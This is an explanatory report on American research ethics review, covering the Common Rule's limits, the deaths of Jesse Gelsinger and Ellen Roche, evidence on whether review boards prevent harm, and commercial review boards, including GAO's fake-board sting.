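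The restriction also protects unpopular research. An economist might want to test whether people find jobs faster when their welfare payments shrink. Board members who oppose welfare cuts might fear that politicians would use the results, and without the restriction they could call this a risk and reject the study. An unelected committee would then decide which facts the public may learn. The board's job is to ask what happens to the families whose payments shrink during the experiment.

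The problem with the rule is that the board can count the good that new knowledge may do, but should not count the harm it may do. The board must ask whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and "the importance of the knowledge" that may result.

In a hypothetical vaccine trial, researchers study volunteers' blood to find out which mutations would let a flu virus escape their antibodies. The board would weigh the volunteers' sore arms and fevers against the value of the findings for designing better vaccines. Somebody could use the same findings to design a more dangerous virus, but the board should leave that risk out of its decision. A more important discovery therefore makes the trial easier to approve, even if its importance is also what makes it dangerous.

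A board could probably raise such a worry without breaking the rule, since the clause uses the word "should," and the researchers might listen. But the board would have no criterion for refusing approval. Deleting the clause would not help much, because the central test would still concern risks to subjects and the board would still lack anyone qualified to judge a weapon's design. A laboratory that made the same discovery using only cells and animals would never have to apply to the board.

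The clause does not cover an accidental escape, because an escape results from doing the research rather than applying its findings. A board may therefore consider that danger, though the approval criteria do not require it to.

### The limit to federal money

The 1974 Act could have supported broader rules than the ones HHS wrote in 1981. The Act required an institution seeking federal money to have a board to review research on people conducted at or sponsored by the institution, and it did not limit this requirement to studies the government paid for. HHS limited its rules mainly to research that it conducted or funded.

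Universities voluntarily closed part of the gap. For years, the assurance they sign for the government let them choose to apply the Common Rule to all their research on people, whoever paid for it. Universities that did so gave federal officials authority over their privately funded studies too. Many others declined but promised similar protection under their own policies, which they could enforce or change as they liked. Either way, if a professor had one federal grant and one corporate sponsor, the same board usually reviewed both projects.

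HHS considered making this compulsory in 2011. Ghose reported in *An Overhaul for Human Research?* that one idea was to cover every study at an institution with federal funding, even studies paid for by a drug company. By 2015 the proposal covered only clinical trials. It would have applied the Common Rule to all trials at American institutions that received federal money for research on people, whatever the trials' source of funds, except those the FDA already regulated. The final rule of 2017 left the extension out.

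Even the 2015 version would have covered little of the work in private laboratories. It would have applied only to institutions with some federal research money, so it would not have covered a company funded entirely by investors. It was also limited to clinical trials, which excludes work on viruses in dishes and most experiments that a software company might run on its users.

Another weakness of a rule tied to funding is that it constrains researchers more than the government that pays them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, cut off many grants in 2025. Simon (2026) argues in the law review comment *Cuts That Will Never Heal* that these cuts showed how little protection trial participants have when the government ends funding for policy reasons. A researcher who wants to stop a trial early has to consider what happens to the volunteers,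 but Simon describes the difficulties patients face in trying to hold the NIH to a similar duty.

### The revision planned in 2026

In the summer of 2026, HHS put a further revision of the Common Rule on its regulatory agenda, the public list of rules it intends to write. PRIM&R's *Public Policy Research Ethics Resources*, a research-ethics association's policy tracker, dates the entry to July 1. The item, RIN 0937-AA16, is listed in APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), compiled for public universities, as "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight."

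HHS wants to exempt more low-risk studies, clarify what "undue influence" means, and require less review for negligible changes to a protocol. Avi Blizovsky (2026), who examined the official documents for the Israeli science site Hayadan, adds that HHS also wants the rule to suit hospitals that combine research with efforts to improve routine care. That would bring the department back to the distinction between practice and research that the commission drew in 1979.

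In the notice, HHS argues that the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research." It says ambiguous and inflexible rules can hinder scientific breakthroughs and participants' safety, and that efforts to protect participants should focus on high-risk studies. It also admits that some research would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the new exemptions inconsistently.

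Concentrating on dangerous studies is reasonable, and the 2018 rule was based on the same idea. Much depends on who decides that a study is low-risk. Blizovsky points out that the current rule already offers exemptions, expedited review and waivers of consent, and asks what they lack. He also warns against letting someone who benefits from finishing the study quickly assess its risk.

Other critics are much more hostile. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, regards the plan as a favor to private industry at the expense of vulnerable people. In *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (2026), two pseudonymous campaigners ask readers to imagine its effects on immigration detainees, prisoners, nursing-home residents and children.

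These fears go beyond what HHS has announced, since it has not said how it would define undue influence. The agenda item concerns the core text of the HHS regulations, and prisoners and children also have their own sections. Poor adults do not, so the core text's warning about undue influence is their main special protection, and a narrower definition could matter a great deal to them.

HHS had not yet formally proposed the plan when the campaigners wrote on October 28. It would normally have to publish a draft and consider public comments before changing anything, and the 2018 rule remains in force as of December 2026. The FDA is separately trying to align its own regulations with that rule. It published a proposal in September 2022 and now plans to finish in July 2027. Nothing HHS has announced about its new revision would extend the Common Rule to more private research.

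## Deaths in approved trials and the evidence on whether boards prevent harm

By the 1990s, American university hospitals had long had review boards under federal rules, but volunteers in approved studies still occasionally died. Federal investigators examined two of these deaths, one at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999 and one at Johns Hopkins University in 2001. The investigators said the Penn researchers had sent their board misleading reports. At Johns Hopkins, the board approved a study without asking for safety information that a routine search would have found.

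### Jesse Gelsinger and the yearly reports

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, had a rare inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Half the babies born with it die within a month, but he had a milder form and controlled it with a low-protein diet and nearly 50 pills a day. In September 1999 he joined a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. James Wilson's team had modified a cold virus designed to carry working copies of the faulty gene into volunteers' liver cells. According to Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), the trial was meant to test safety as a step toward treating babies, not to improve the volunteers' health.

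Gelsinger was the eighteenth volunteer. Within a day of the infusion he was disoriented and showed signs of jaundice. He then developed a blood-clotting disorder, and his kidneys, liver and lungs failed. He died on September 17, four days after the infusion.

The boards of Penn and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia both oversaw the trial, and Wilson had to ask Penn's board for reapproval every year. The FDA had negotiated over the design before the trial started, and a federal advisory committee on gene therapy had also examined it. The protocol looked cautious. The researchers would treat volunteers in small groups and give later groups higher doses. They would halt the study if a single volunteer had a severe (Grade III) reaction. If two had milder (Grade II) reactions, the researchers would pause the study until both boards and the FDA accepted an explanation.

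The FDA (2002) later charged that Wilson had "repeatedly and deliberately" violated federal regulations. In a long letter to him, it alleged that the team had carried on after two volunteers' liver enzymes rose to Grade III levels, a sign of liver damage. It also accused him of sending Penn's board inaccurate reports three years in a row:

| Report to Penn's board | What the researchers reported | What had happened, according to the FDA |
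|---|---|---|
| August 1997 | No volunteers with adverse effects | All of the first three had had Grade I and Grade II reactions |
| August 1998 | No significant toxicities, and liver enzymes less than 1.5 times the normal limit in the 55.5 percent of volunteers who had a rise | One volunteer's enzymes had reached 7.9 times the limit, a Grade III reaction |
| August 1999 | No serious adverse effects, and "all participants have remained well" | There had been further Grade III reactions |

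Wilson replied that he had sent the board correct figures in the next year's report. The FDA answered that this was too late, because the board had already relied on the wrong figures when it considered whether the doses should keep rising.

The board had some of the information, but it was hard to find. In 1997 the team raised the limit on ammonia in a volunteer's blood from 50 micromoles to 70. The new protocol opened with a list of dozens of changes that did not include this one, so a board member would have had to notice it on page 19. The team then treated a man whose ammonia was 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before.

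The FDA blacked out the volunteers' names in its letter, but The Daily Pennsylvanian's *NIH calls for stricter reporting protocols* (1999) reported that the agency had accused the team of admitting Gelsinger although his liver was not working at the required level. Another charge in the letter probably concerns him. The team had agreed to treat at most one man in each group, and always last, because men with the disorder may be more fragile. However, it treated a man second in the sixth group. If the earlier groups had three members each, plus one extra volunteer whom the FDA required, that man was the eighteenth volunteer.

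The consent form was also out of date. In October 1998 a monkey given the trial's virus developed the same kind of clotting disorder that Gelsinger later had, and the researchers had to put down two more monkeys given related viruses. They did not add this risk to the form. They also left out a warning against donating blood, sperm or eggs, an omission that could have affected people outside the trial. The FDA had requested the warning in 1996, and Wilson had confirmed in writing that he had added it.

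Honest reports might not have stopped the trial. The FDA knew about at least one of the Grade III reactions and responded by requiring one more volunteer in the same dose group. A fully informed board might have made a similar choice. The case for honest consent is stronger, because a form that described what happened to the monkeys and the earlier reactions would have given Gelsinger a real chance to refuse.

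The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient's Death* reported that Penn's scientists acknowledged lapses but did not believe these had caused Gelsinger's death. Wilson said nobody could have predicted such a reaction. He later concluded that Gelsinger had probably been exposed to the cold virus before, and that his antibodies had worsened his reaction to the second exposure.

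Wilson had a stake in Genovo, a private company that provided 20 percent of his institute's budget. In 2000 Targeted Genetics agreed to buy Genovo in a deal that Seachrist, writing for BioWorld, valued at $67 million. Wilson received stock worth about $13.5 million, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Traber out U seeking successor* (2000). He said he had played no part in the decision to merge and denied that financial considerations had affected the trial.

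Nobody has shown that they did. But Penn had its own interest in Genovo's success. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors letting researchers choose their review board, points out that Penn had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policy and granted Genovo exclusive licenses, and that the people overseeing the research were mostly Penn faculty.

The FDA halted all of the institute's gene-therapy trials in January 2000, citing "numerous serious deficiencies" in how the institute had monitored this one (*Govt suspends U gene therapy research*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2000). The family sued, and Penn settled. In 2005 Penn paid the government $514,000, and Wilson accepted five years of restrictions on his research with human subjects.

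Poor reporting extended beyond Penn. Federal officials found that 691 volunteers in gene-therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and that researchers had reported only 39 of these cases promptly.

### Ellen Roche and the old journals

Ellen Roche was a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins's asthma center. In 2001 she volunteered for a study of how healthy lungs resist the narrowing of the airways that asthma causes. The researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, a drug doctors had used in the 1950s to treat high blood pressure. The FDA had never approved it for inhaling. Roche developed a cough, then her lungs failed, and she died on June 2, about a month after taking the drug.

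Medical journals had linked hexamethonium to lung damage decades earlier, and no one had hidden this from the board. Alkis Togias, who led the study, had searched a standard database and current textbooks and found four studies covering only 20 people in total. He did not look in the journals of the 1950s. According to PBS's *Research Halt*, federal investigators concluded that routine internet searches would have found the problem. The board had not received enough information on the drug's safety and had not asked for more.

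Hopkins officials said the board had relied on Togias because its members knew him as an experienced researcher. Togias's lawyer said Togias had relied on the board to tell him whether he needed the FDA's permission to use the drug. An FDA adviser told Bren (2001), writing for the agency's magazine, that the FDA would have reviewed the toxicity data itself if the researchers had consulted the agency, and would have required a warning that the drug was unapproved and that its risks might be unknown.

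The consent form called hexamethonium a "medication." Hopkins's investigating committee judged the form "inadequate" and thought the board should have rejected it, according to *Consent form blamed in fatality at Johns Hopkins* (2001). An earlier volunteer's cough and shortness of breath had also been a warning, but Togias attributed them to a cold and did not report them.

The university's boards were badly overloaded. Until that June, a single board at Hopkins met once every two weeks and handled 800 new protocols a year, about thirty per meeting, while also monitoring the studies it had already approved. This figure comes from *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards* (2007) by David Hyman, a law professor and critic of the system. Small subcommittees did most of the work, and the full board never discussed most protocols individually. FDA inspectors found inadequate minutes for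 six of 21 meetings.

### Three days without permission

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) could punish Hopkins severely by suspending the written assurance on which the university's federal grants depended. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) explains that such a suspension effectively stops all research that needs a board's approval.

Five OHRP staff members visited Hopkins on July 16–18, 2001, with three outside experts and someone from the FDA. According to the letter that OHRP (2001) sent the next day, they met the chairs of the university's boards and read the files of more than 60 protocols. OHRP suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. The order covered 2,400 experiments, 15,000 patients and volunteers, and about $300 million in funding. It exempted studies that were in the interests of the people already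 enrolled, such as some trials of treatments for fatal diseases. Hopkins also agreed to suspend FDA-regulated research that the government did not fund.

Edward Miller, the dean, called the measures "draconian" and said that one healthy volunteer had died in more than a hundred years of trials at Hopkins. But he said the university would comply fully, and it produced a plan within days. On July 22, OHRP (2001) accepted the plan and restored the assurance. Hopkins promised another board for its main medical campus and training for all board members and staff. It also had to review its riskier studies again before they could resume.

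Hopkins received more federal money for research on people than any other university, so it could not resist the regulators for long. The threat was also credible, because HHS suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities between 1998 and 2002, according to the Institute for Progress.

But the sanction came after the death. OHRP had written to Hopkins about its concerns the previous October. Miller said the university replied on December 28 and then heard nothing for seven months. Roche enrolled and died during those months.

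Hyman complains that the investigators concentrated on minutes and subcommittees and never asked whether better paperwork would have saved Roche. This is partly unfair, since they also criticized the failure to find the published warnings. In a follow-up that October, OHRP also looked at the quality of discussion. It praised the board at Hopkins's Bayview hospital and worried that the chairs of the medical school's boards were dominating their meetings. Still, missing minutes are much easier to prove than poor judgment. The Institute for Progress argues that universities responded to the shutdowns by hiring compliance staff to document every step, and that this documentation gradually displaced ethical discussion.

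### What researchers have measured

Investigators can reconstruct a death in an approved trial, but they have no similar record of deaths that review boards prevented. Researchers have published a good deal about the boards, but almost none of it examines whether they prevent harm.

Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards in 2011. They found that boards interpreted the same rules differently, and concluded that data on the risks research participants actually face would help. For *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015), Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues screened 4,234 titles and abstracts from around the world and kept 198 papers. Of these, 53 percent examined boards' structures and procedures, 31 percent measured variation between boards, 28 percent measured the time that review took, and 12 percent measured its cost. Only seven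 papers studied research participants.

Nicholls and colleagues found no controlled trial of any review procedure, randomized or otherwise. Only two of the studies they found followed a board's work over time. One traced the projects that a British committee had approved between 1970 and 1978 and found that 43 percent had finished, 26 percent were still running and 20 percent had been abandoned. These figures are little evidence of whether anyone was hurt. Another team that wanted to follow up approved trials had trouble getting ethics approval itself, because it had not asked the researchers running those trials for consent to read their applications.

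The strongest evidence against the boards comes from studies that submitted the same protocol to many of them. Hyman describes an observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. The researchers had planned it so that expedited review would be enough, but 31 sites sent it to the full board and one turned it down, while another decided that it needed no review at all. Approval took from 52 to 798 days, and the staff spent about 4,700 hours on the process. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risks to participants, and two of those sites insisted.

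In a different experiment, researchers tested whether boards could spot bad research. They wrote three deliberately flawed medical protocols and sent them to 32 boards at major universities, of which 22 took part. The boards caught only the most glaring problems. One of the researchers said that the changes the boards suggested would have made bad projects worse.

These results suggest that boards don't reliably apply a common standard, but we can't tell from their disagreement which board is right. In *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, the bioethicist David Hunter (2015) recalls a study in several countries whose researchers complained that a New Zealand committee was overzealous. He points out that the committee may have been the only one to notice a real risk.

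Lidz and colleagues observed 20 board panels at ten large medical institutions as they reviewed 104 protocols. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of cases. Half of the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits. Where a study carried more than minimal risk, 21 percent of reviews did not discuss ways to reduce it. Members may have considered these matters privately before the meeting, so the figures probably overstate how often they were neglected. Consent forms also deserve attention, since they were seriously defective at both Penn and Hopkins, but a better form would not have made inhaling hexamethonium less dangerous.

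*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found 38 studies of who sits on boards and how members are trained, but little evidence about what kind of membership or training makes a board effective. In several of the studies, scientists dominated the discussion, while lay members concentrated on the consent form and deferred to the scientists on everything else.

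Also in 2025, Michael Wilkes and colleagues examined how boards judge scientific merit, according to Kusterbeck's *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (2025). They worked largely from the boards' written procedures, which are evidence of what boards intend to do, not of what they do in meetings.

The closest thing to direct evidence that boards prevent harm comes from the letters they send to researchers. Hunter cites a British study of such letters, from which one can infer the harms that the committees' objections would have prevented. Most of these harms were minor, and preventing them counts as a benefit only if the committees were right to object.

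### Why prevented harm is hard to count

GAO found in 2023 that neither OHRP nor the FDA had assessed how effectively review protects people. Audits and voluntary accreditation don't measure this either, because they mostly check a board's structure and procedures (Coleman and Bouësseau, 2008, *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*).

One obstacle is that almost all American medical research that could seriously hurt someone has to go through a board, so there is no similar body of unreviewed research for comparison. Comparing today with the 1960s would not help much, because medicine, the law and researchers' attitudes have changed since then.

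Serious harm is also rare, which makes any effect of review hard to detect. Suppose that one volunteer in 10,000 dies in unreviewed research, and that review halves the rate. By the standard sample-size formula, an experiment would need about 470,000 volunteers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, the suspension at Hopkins, the country's largest recipient of federal money for such research, covered 15,000 volunteers.

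Basic statistics are missing too. Hunter quotes a 2004 complaint that nobody could say authoritatively how many studies were under way in the United States, how many people took part, or how many died because of the research.

Finally, most of a board's benefit may come before it sees a protocol. A researcher who expects an awkward question may make a study safer before submitting it, or abandon the idea. These cases never appear in the board's records. A board that rejects almost nothing could therefore be useless, or it could be deterring researchers so effectively that they never submit unacceptable studies.

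*The IRB Review System* (APS Observer, 2001) proposed that a board spend a year approving a random half of its applications without reading them, then compare the number of problems in the two groups. The two psychologists who wrote it doubted that there would be any difference. But if all applicants expected a review, the deterrent effect would be equally strong in both groups. The experiment would then show what the board's reading adds, but not what would happen without boards.

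The bioethicist David Resnik argues in *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) that more research on staffing, speed and consistency will not show whether boards work unless it also includes data on participants' welfare and rights. He suggests randomized trials, or cohort studies that follow participants forward in time.

Federal rules require review of risky, federally funded trials, but researchers could randomly assign protocols to different kinds of review. Half could go to an ordinary board and half to a board with a librarian who searches for earlier reports of harm. Deaths would still be too rare to compare, so researchers could instead count less serious injuries, unreported side effects, and volunteers who misunderstood what they had agreed to, all of which are probably common enough to measure.

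### The argument that boards cost lives

"There is no empirical evidence that IRBs have any benefit whatsoever," Hyman wrote in 2007. This is a fair description of the literature, but it doesn't prove that boards are useless, because hardly anyone had looked for benefits in a way that could detect them. The costs are easier to document. Hyman cites a study of 63 academic medical centers whose boards cost a median of $742,000 a year to run. Researchers on one project spent 17 percent of their budget getting approval from seven more boards after the first had approved it.

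Hyman also explains why boards might be too cautious. A board that approves a study that kills someone faces lawsuits, newspaper stories and perhaps a shutdown by federal regulators. But when a board blocks or delays a study that would have saved lives, the patients who die will never know that the study could have helped them, and the researcher has a strong reason to keep quiet because the same board will review the next project.

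Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, tried to estimate how many people die this way. Their main example was ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in about 17,200 heart-attack patients in 16 countries. Together the two drugs cut deaths from vascular causes over five weeks by 42 percent. British doctors could enroll a patient after only mentioning the research, and they recruited about 6,000. American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form, and only about 400 joined. If the United States had recruited as many patients each month as Britain, the trial would have finished eight months earlier.

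Hunter sets out the calculation, which multiplies four numbers:

- 19,633 American heart-attack patients a month who could have had the treatment
- a 5.6-percentage-point reduction in the risk of death
- 8 months of delay
- a 75-percentage-point rise in doctors' use of the treatment after the trial

The result was 6,538 deaths in the United States, or about 6,600 using the rounded figures here. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed delay. If American doctors had matched the British rate per head of population, the trial would have finished about 20 months sooner, and the same formula would give more than 16,000 deaths.

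Hunter, who defends ethics review, makes three objections. The first is that the delay came from asking patients for informed consent, which researchers owe them whether or not a board requires it. This is right in principle, but it does not settle how detailed the consent had to be. A doctor needs only a minute to explain the main risks to someone having a heart attack, and it is hard to see what 1,750 words added.

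Second, ISIS-2 was an unusually successful trial of a treatment for a very common condition. Many trials show no benefit, and delaying those causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider acknowledged that results like ISIS-2's are rare, and they did not claim to have weighed the whole system's drawbacks against its benefits. Other critics have used Whitney and Schneider's figure less carefully.

Hunter's third objection is less convincing. It is that researchers waiting for approval get on with other work, so the total amount of research hardly falls. Even if researchers finish as many trials each year, a two-month wait for approval can delay each useful result by up to two months, and some patients will die in the meantime. Christie and colleagues made a rough estimate of these deaths for Australia in 2007. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about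 1 percent a year, or 360 lives. A delay of two months, a sixth of a year, would therefore lead to about 60 more deaths annually. The estimate assumes that all the improvement comes from research and that review delays all of that research, so the true figure is probably lower, though not necessarily zero.

Whitney later went much further in his book *From Oversight to Overkill*. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands, compared with looser review rather than no review. Both numbers are uncertain, because nobody has counted the deaths that boards prevent, and the estimate of deaths caused depends on how many trials resemble ISIS-2. Delay plausibly kills more people than unsafe trials would, because far more people have heart attacks than volunteer for experiments.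 But the system also exists to stop researchers from using people without their agreement, which a count of deaths doesn't measure.

There is better evidence about the burden of repeated reviews. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (2012), a review of earlier studies, found a likely burden only when several local boards review the same multicenter study. Hunter agrees that regulators should end repeated reviews that add nothing. Since 2018 the NIH has required a single board for the multisite studies it funds. In a flu-vaccine trial cited by the Institute for Progress, hospitals that used a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 for the others. Some of the hospitals that had formally handed over the review still did parts of it themselves.

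## Drug companies and commercial review boards

Drug and device companies are subject to ethics review more fully than any other private laboratories. The FDA's review requirement depends on the product being tested, so it applies even when companies pay for their own trials.

### A rule attached to the product

The FDA's rules cover experiments that test a drug, medical device, food additive or other regulated product on people if the sponsor (usually the company behind the trial) needs the agency's permission to begin. They also cover experiments that don't need permission if the sponsor intends to use the results in a later application.

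Before a company gives a new blood-pressure pill to its first volunteer, it must get a review board's approval and the volunteer's consent. It must also file an application with the FDA, which takes effect after 30 days unless the agency objects. When the company later applies to sell the pill, the FDA can disregard data from any trial that a board did not review.

Under the eCFR, the company may still have to hand over the results of an unreviewed trial. Those results can damage its application by revealing a side effect, but the company cannot count on them to show that the pill works, so it has little reason to run such a trial.

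The FDA can also halt a trial that is under way, as it did with Penn's gene-therapy trials in 2000. If a board breaks the rules, the agency can make it end studies where stopping would not endanger the volunteers. The agency can refuse data from a study if the board that reviewed it will not let inspectors see its records. In a life-threatening emergency with no standard treatment and no time for review, a doctor may use an experimental product before board review and report it to the board within five working days. The FDA can also waive board review for particular studies or whole classes of research if a sponsor asks.

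These powers do not guarantee careful review. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress by GAO's head of special investigations, describes a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 in a trial of an antipsychotic drug at a Texas research center. He had spent 22 days under the researchers' care with fever, severe diarrhea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure that volunteers were told about them. The lead researcher repeatedly left the trial to a man who was not licensed to practice medicine in the United States. The FDA discovered the board's repeated violations only when it investigated the death.

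Much private research never leads to an application. Surgery can kill, but if a company pays for a trial of a new surgical technique that involves no new drug or device, neither the FDA's rules nor the Common Rule applies.

### How ethics review became a business

GAO counts commercial boards as independent boards, which have no tie to any organization that conducts or sponsors research. Some independent boards are non-profit. The first opened in 1968, but for years they had few potential clients because the FDA required review only for research at institutions that accepted responsibility for the study, or on people living in mental institutions.

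The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Standards for Institutional Review Boards for Clinical Investigations* (1981) set the standards that boards still follow. It also extended review to trials run by doctors in private practice, many of whom had no hospital board to use. The FDA told these doctors that they could use an existing board, one created by the sponsor, or one set up by another body such as a community hospital. The agency later suggested that independent boards had multiplied in response.

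Drug companies also began running far more trials. Around 1989, their spending on trials overtook the NIH's budget. Independent boards could review this work quickly, and federal officials gradually made them easier to use. In 2006 the FDA recommended using a single board for trials with many sites. Over the next few years OHRP made clear that it would not hold a university liable for an outside board's breaches of the Common Rule.

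The number of independent boards grew until about 2007, when they began to merge. Private equity firms, which typically buy companies, combine them and sell them at a profit, had noticed that ethics review made money. Western IRB and Copernicus Group merged in 2012 to form WCG, which then bought four more boards. Chesapeake and Schulman Associates merged in 2017 to form Advarra. The two had already bought six boards between them, and Advarra has since bought at least three more.

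By 2021, independent boards reviewed 48 percent of the drug research in the FDA's records, up from 25 percent in 2012, though they made up only about 2 percent of the country's 2,300 boards. Universities reviewed 42 percent. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92 percent of the research that independent boards reviewed, which implies that they reviewed about 44 percent of the total. The true share may differ, because investigators supply this information voluntarily and the pandemic had shut down much university research.

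### Clients who can go elsewhere

A commercial board is paid by the companies whose studies it reviews. A sponsor that finds a board too strict can send its next protocol to a different one. It can even take a rejected protocol to another board, since the FDA's rules for boards do not forbid it. Most of the eleven experts GAO interviewed worried that private investors' interest in profit or speed might make boards less attentive to the people in the trials.

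GAO also found two less obvious conflicts. The company that owns a board may sell other services to the same sponsors, such as advice on designing trials, and its investors may hold stakes in companies that sponsor research. The federal rules on conflicts of interest cover individual board members, but they do not require the company that runs a board to manage its own conflicts. Many do so anyway. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample kept business staff off the board, and some firms forbid members to own shares in the company. These precautions are sensible, but members without shares still know that the sponsor is paying for the review.

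University boards have conflicts of interest too, as Penn's stake in Genovo showed. GAO cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, in which a quarter of those with a conflict had voted on a protocol affected by that conflict.

Defenders of commercial boards usually cite speed first. Four independent boards told GAO that they took about a week to begin reviewing a protocol, compared with three to eight weeks at three boards at research institutions. Final approval took about three weeks at two independent boards and 18 weeks at two institutional ones. These samples are tiny, but there is a plausible explanation for the difference. Independent boards often meet several times a week, and they can pay their members and hire specialist staff. University boards depend largely on volunteers with other jobs, and some try to improve a study's design rather than just asking whether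 it will hurt anyone.

Another advantage of a single board is that it gives fifty hospitals the same answer, which is useful because local boards disagree so much. Defenders can also argue that concern for reputation keeps boards careful, since a sponsor that has spent years on a drug has good reason to avoid a board whose approval the FDA might question. But this works only if someone finds out which boards are careless. FDA inspectors recorded the most serious class of violation in 7 percent of their inspections of independent boards between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, compared with 4 percent for all boards. This is only weak evidence that independent boards protect people less well, because the violations most often concerned missing written procedures and inadequate minutes.

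Commercial boards are also far from the research they review. Only two of the six in GAO's sample made routine visits to research sites, while four of the five institutional boards did. Two of the other four commercial boards said they expected sponsors to supervise the sites and report violations, which leaves much of the supervision to the party that hired the board. However, none of the institutional boards made routine visits when they reviewed research for somebody else, so distance may explain the difference better than profit does.

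### The board that did not exist

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators tested the ethics review system by setting up a fake review board. It had fictitious officials, a mailbox and a website, and its advertisements promised "Fast Approval!" Six real companies contacted the board. One sent a protocol and asked the board to approve adding a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The investigators, who had no medical expertise, declined the work and destroyed the papers.

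The board could have approved the trial without registering with any federal agency, because the trial was privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulated. It seems that no federal rule required the company to seek review either, but it did so anyway, from a board that advertised its speed. Companies that seek review voluntarily can also decide how thorough it will be.

The investigators then registered their board with HHS and invented a medical device company. They applied for the written assurance that federal research funding requires, and named their own board as the reviewer. HHS approved the application after receiving an online form and a faxed signature.

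The law required HHS to consider whether the board was adequate, but Kutz reports that HHS did not. Three employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. Officials said they would not consider more checking worthwhile even with more resources, because they expected to catch impostors at the grant application stage. But an assurance is also useful to a company that never applies for a grant. GAO put the assurance number on the fake company's website, and representatives of a real board later said it had made the company look credible.

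### The gel that one board approved

The invented company, Device Med-Systems, wanted to test a gel called Adhesiabloc on women after surgery. According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, the investigators modeled the gel on a real product the FDA had withdrawn from the market. They forged a researcher's résumé and medical license, then sent the protocol to three commercial boards that required relatively little initial paperwork.

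Adhesiabloc matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices, which a company cannot test on people without the agency's permission. The investigators got around this requirement by claiming the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale.

Coast IRB, a commercial board in Colorado Springs, believed them, though a quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance. In its minutes, Coast wrote that "risk assessment is not required" and described the gel as "probably very safe." The board asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, then approved the trial by seven votes to none without seeing the animal studies mentioned in the protocol. Coast advertised a "triple check" for quality on its website and had approved trials for major drug companies.

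The other two boards, Argus in Arizona and Fox in Illinois, turned the proposal down. One asked for the results of the animal studies. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions, and asked several questions about when and where the testing would happen. The investigators withdrew because they did not know enough to answer. An employee of one board later called the protocol "junk," and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." None of the three boards questioned the forged résumé or license.

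A sample of three boards, chosen partly for their light paperwork, is not enough to estimate how many others would have approved the gel. The two refusals show that a commercial board can turn away a paying client. But a sponsor needs only one approval, so a real company could have used Coast's and ignored the two refusals.

Coast said it discovered the fraud itself on March 6, 2009, and reported it, according to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*. At a hearing later that month, Representative Bart Stupak accused the company of caring more about its "financial bottom-line" than about patients' lives. According to BioWorld, Coast replied that GAO had committed mail and wire fraud, that no real sponsor had ever deceived it, and that no patient in a trial it reviewed had suffered serious physical harm. The last claim would be remarkable, since Coast said it had overseen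 thousands of trials.

In April the FDA sent Coast a warning letter listing five "serious violations." Coast stopped approving new studies and enrolling new patients in existing ones, and planned to send the FDA a list of corrections by the end of the month. Instead it closed, as CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reported, and had to find other boards for about 300 active trials. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported that other boards wondered whether their own checks were good enough.

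The government changed little in response. OHRP added notices to its website explaining that registration does not indicate a board's competence. Since July 2009, the FDA has required boards that review research it regulates to register, but it issued that rule before GAO published its findings. Registration under the FDA's rules remains voluntary for other boards, including any that review only private surgical research of the kind sent to GAO's invented board.

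### Inspections and the missing measure of success

GAO returned to the subject in 2023, after three senators asked about independent boards. It examined how the FDA and OHRP had inspected boards of all kinds over 12 years:

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Boards under its oversight in April 2021 | 1,481 | 2,149 |
| Inspections, fiscal years 2010–2021 | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | 133 | 7 |
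| Studies examined in an inspection | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
| Boards or institutions it restricted | 8 | 0 |

Many boards answer to both agencies, so the first row adds up to more than 2,300. OHRP's average of seven a year includes investigations of complaints. OHRP completed only one routine inspection in 2018 and one in 2019. Until 2018, its officials thought that their authority over independent boards was unclear. They finished their first routine inspection of one in 2022 and found violations.

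The FDA directed too many of its inspections at boards that reviewed a small share of drug research. Hospitals and other health care organizations received 47 percent of the inspections, although their boards never handled more than 15 percent of the drug research in the agency's records. The data that inspectors use to decide which boards to visit were also unreliable. One organization with eight boards had added up all their protocols and reported the total for each board, so each looked eight times as busy as the eight boards' actual average.

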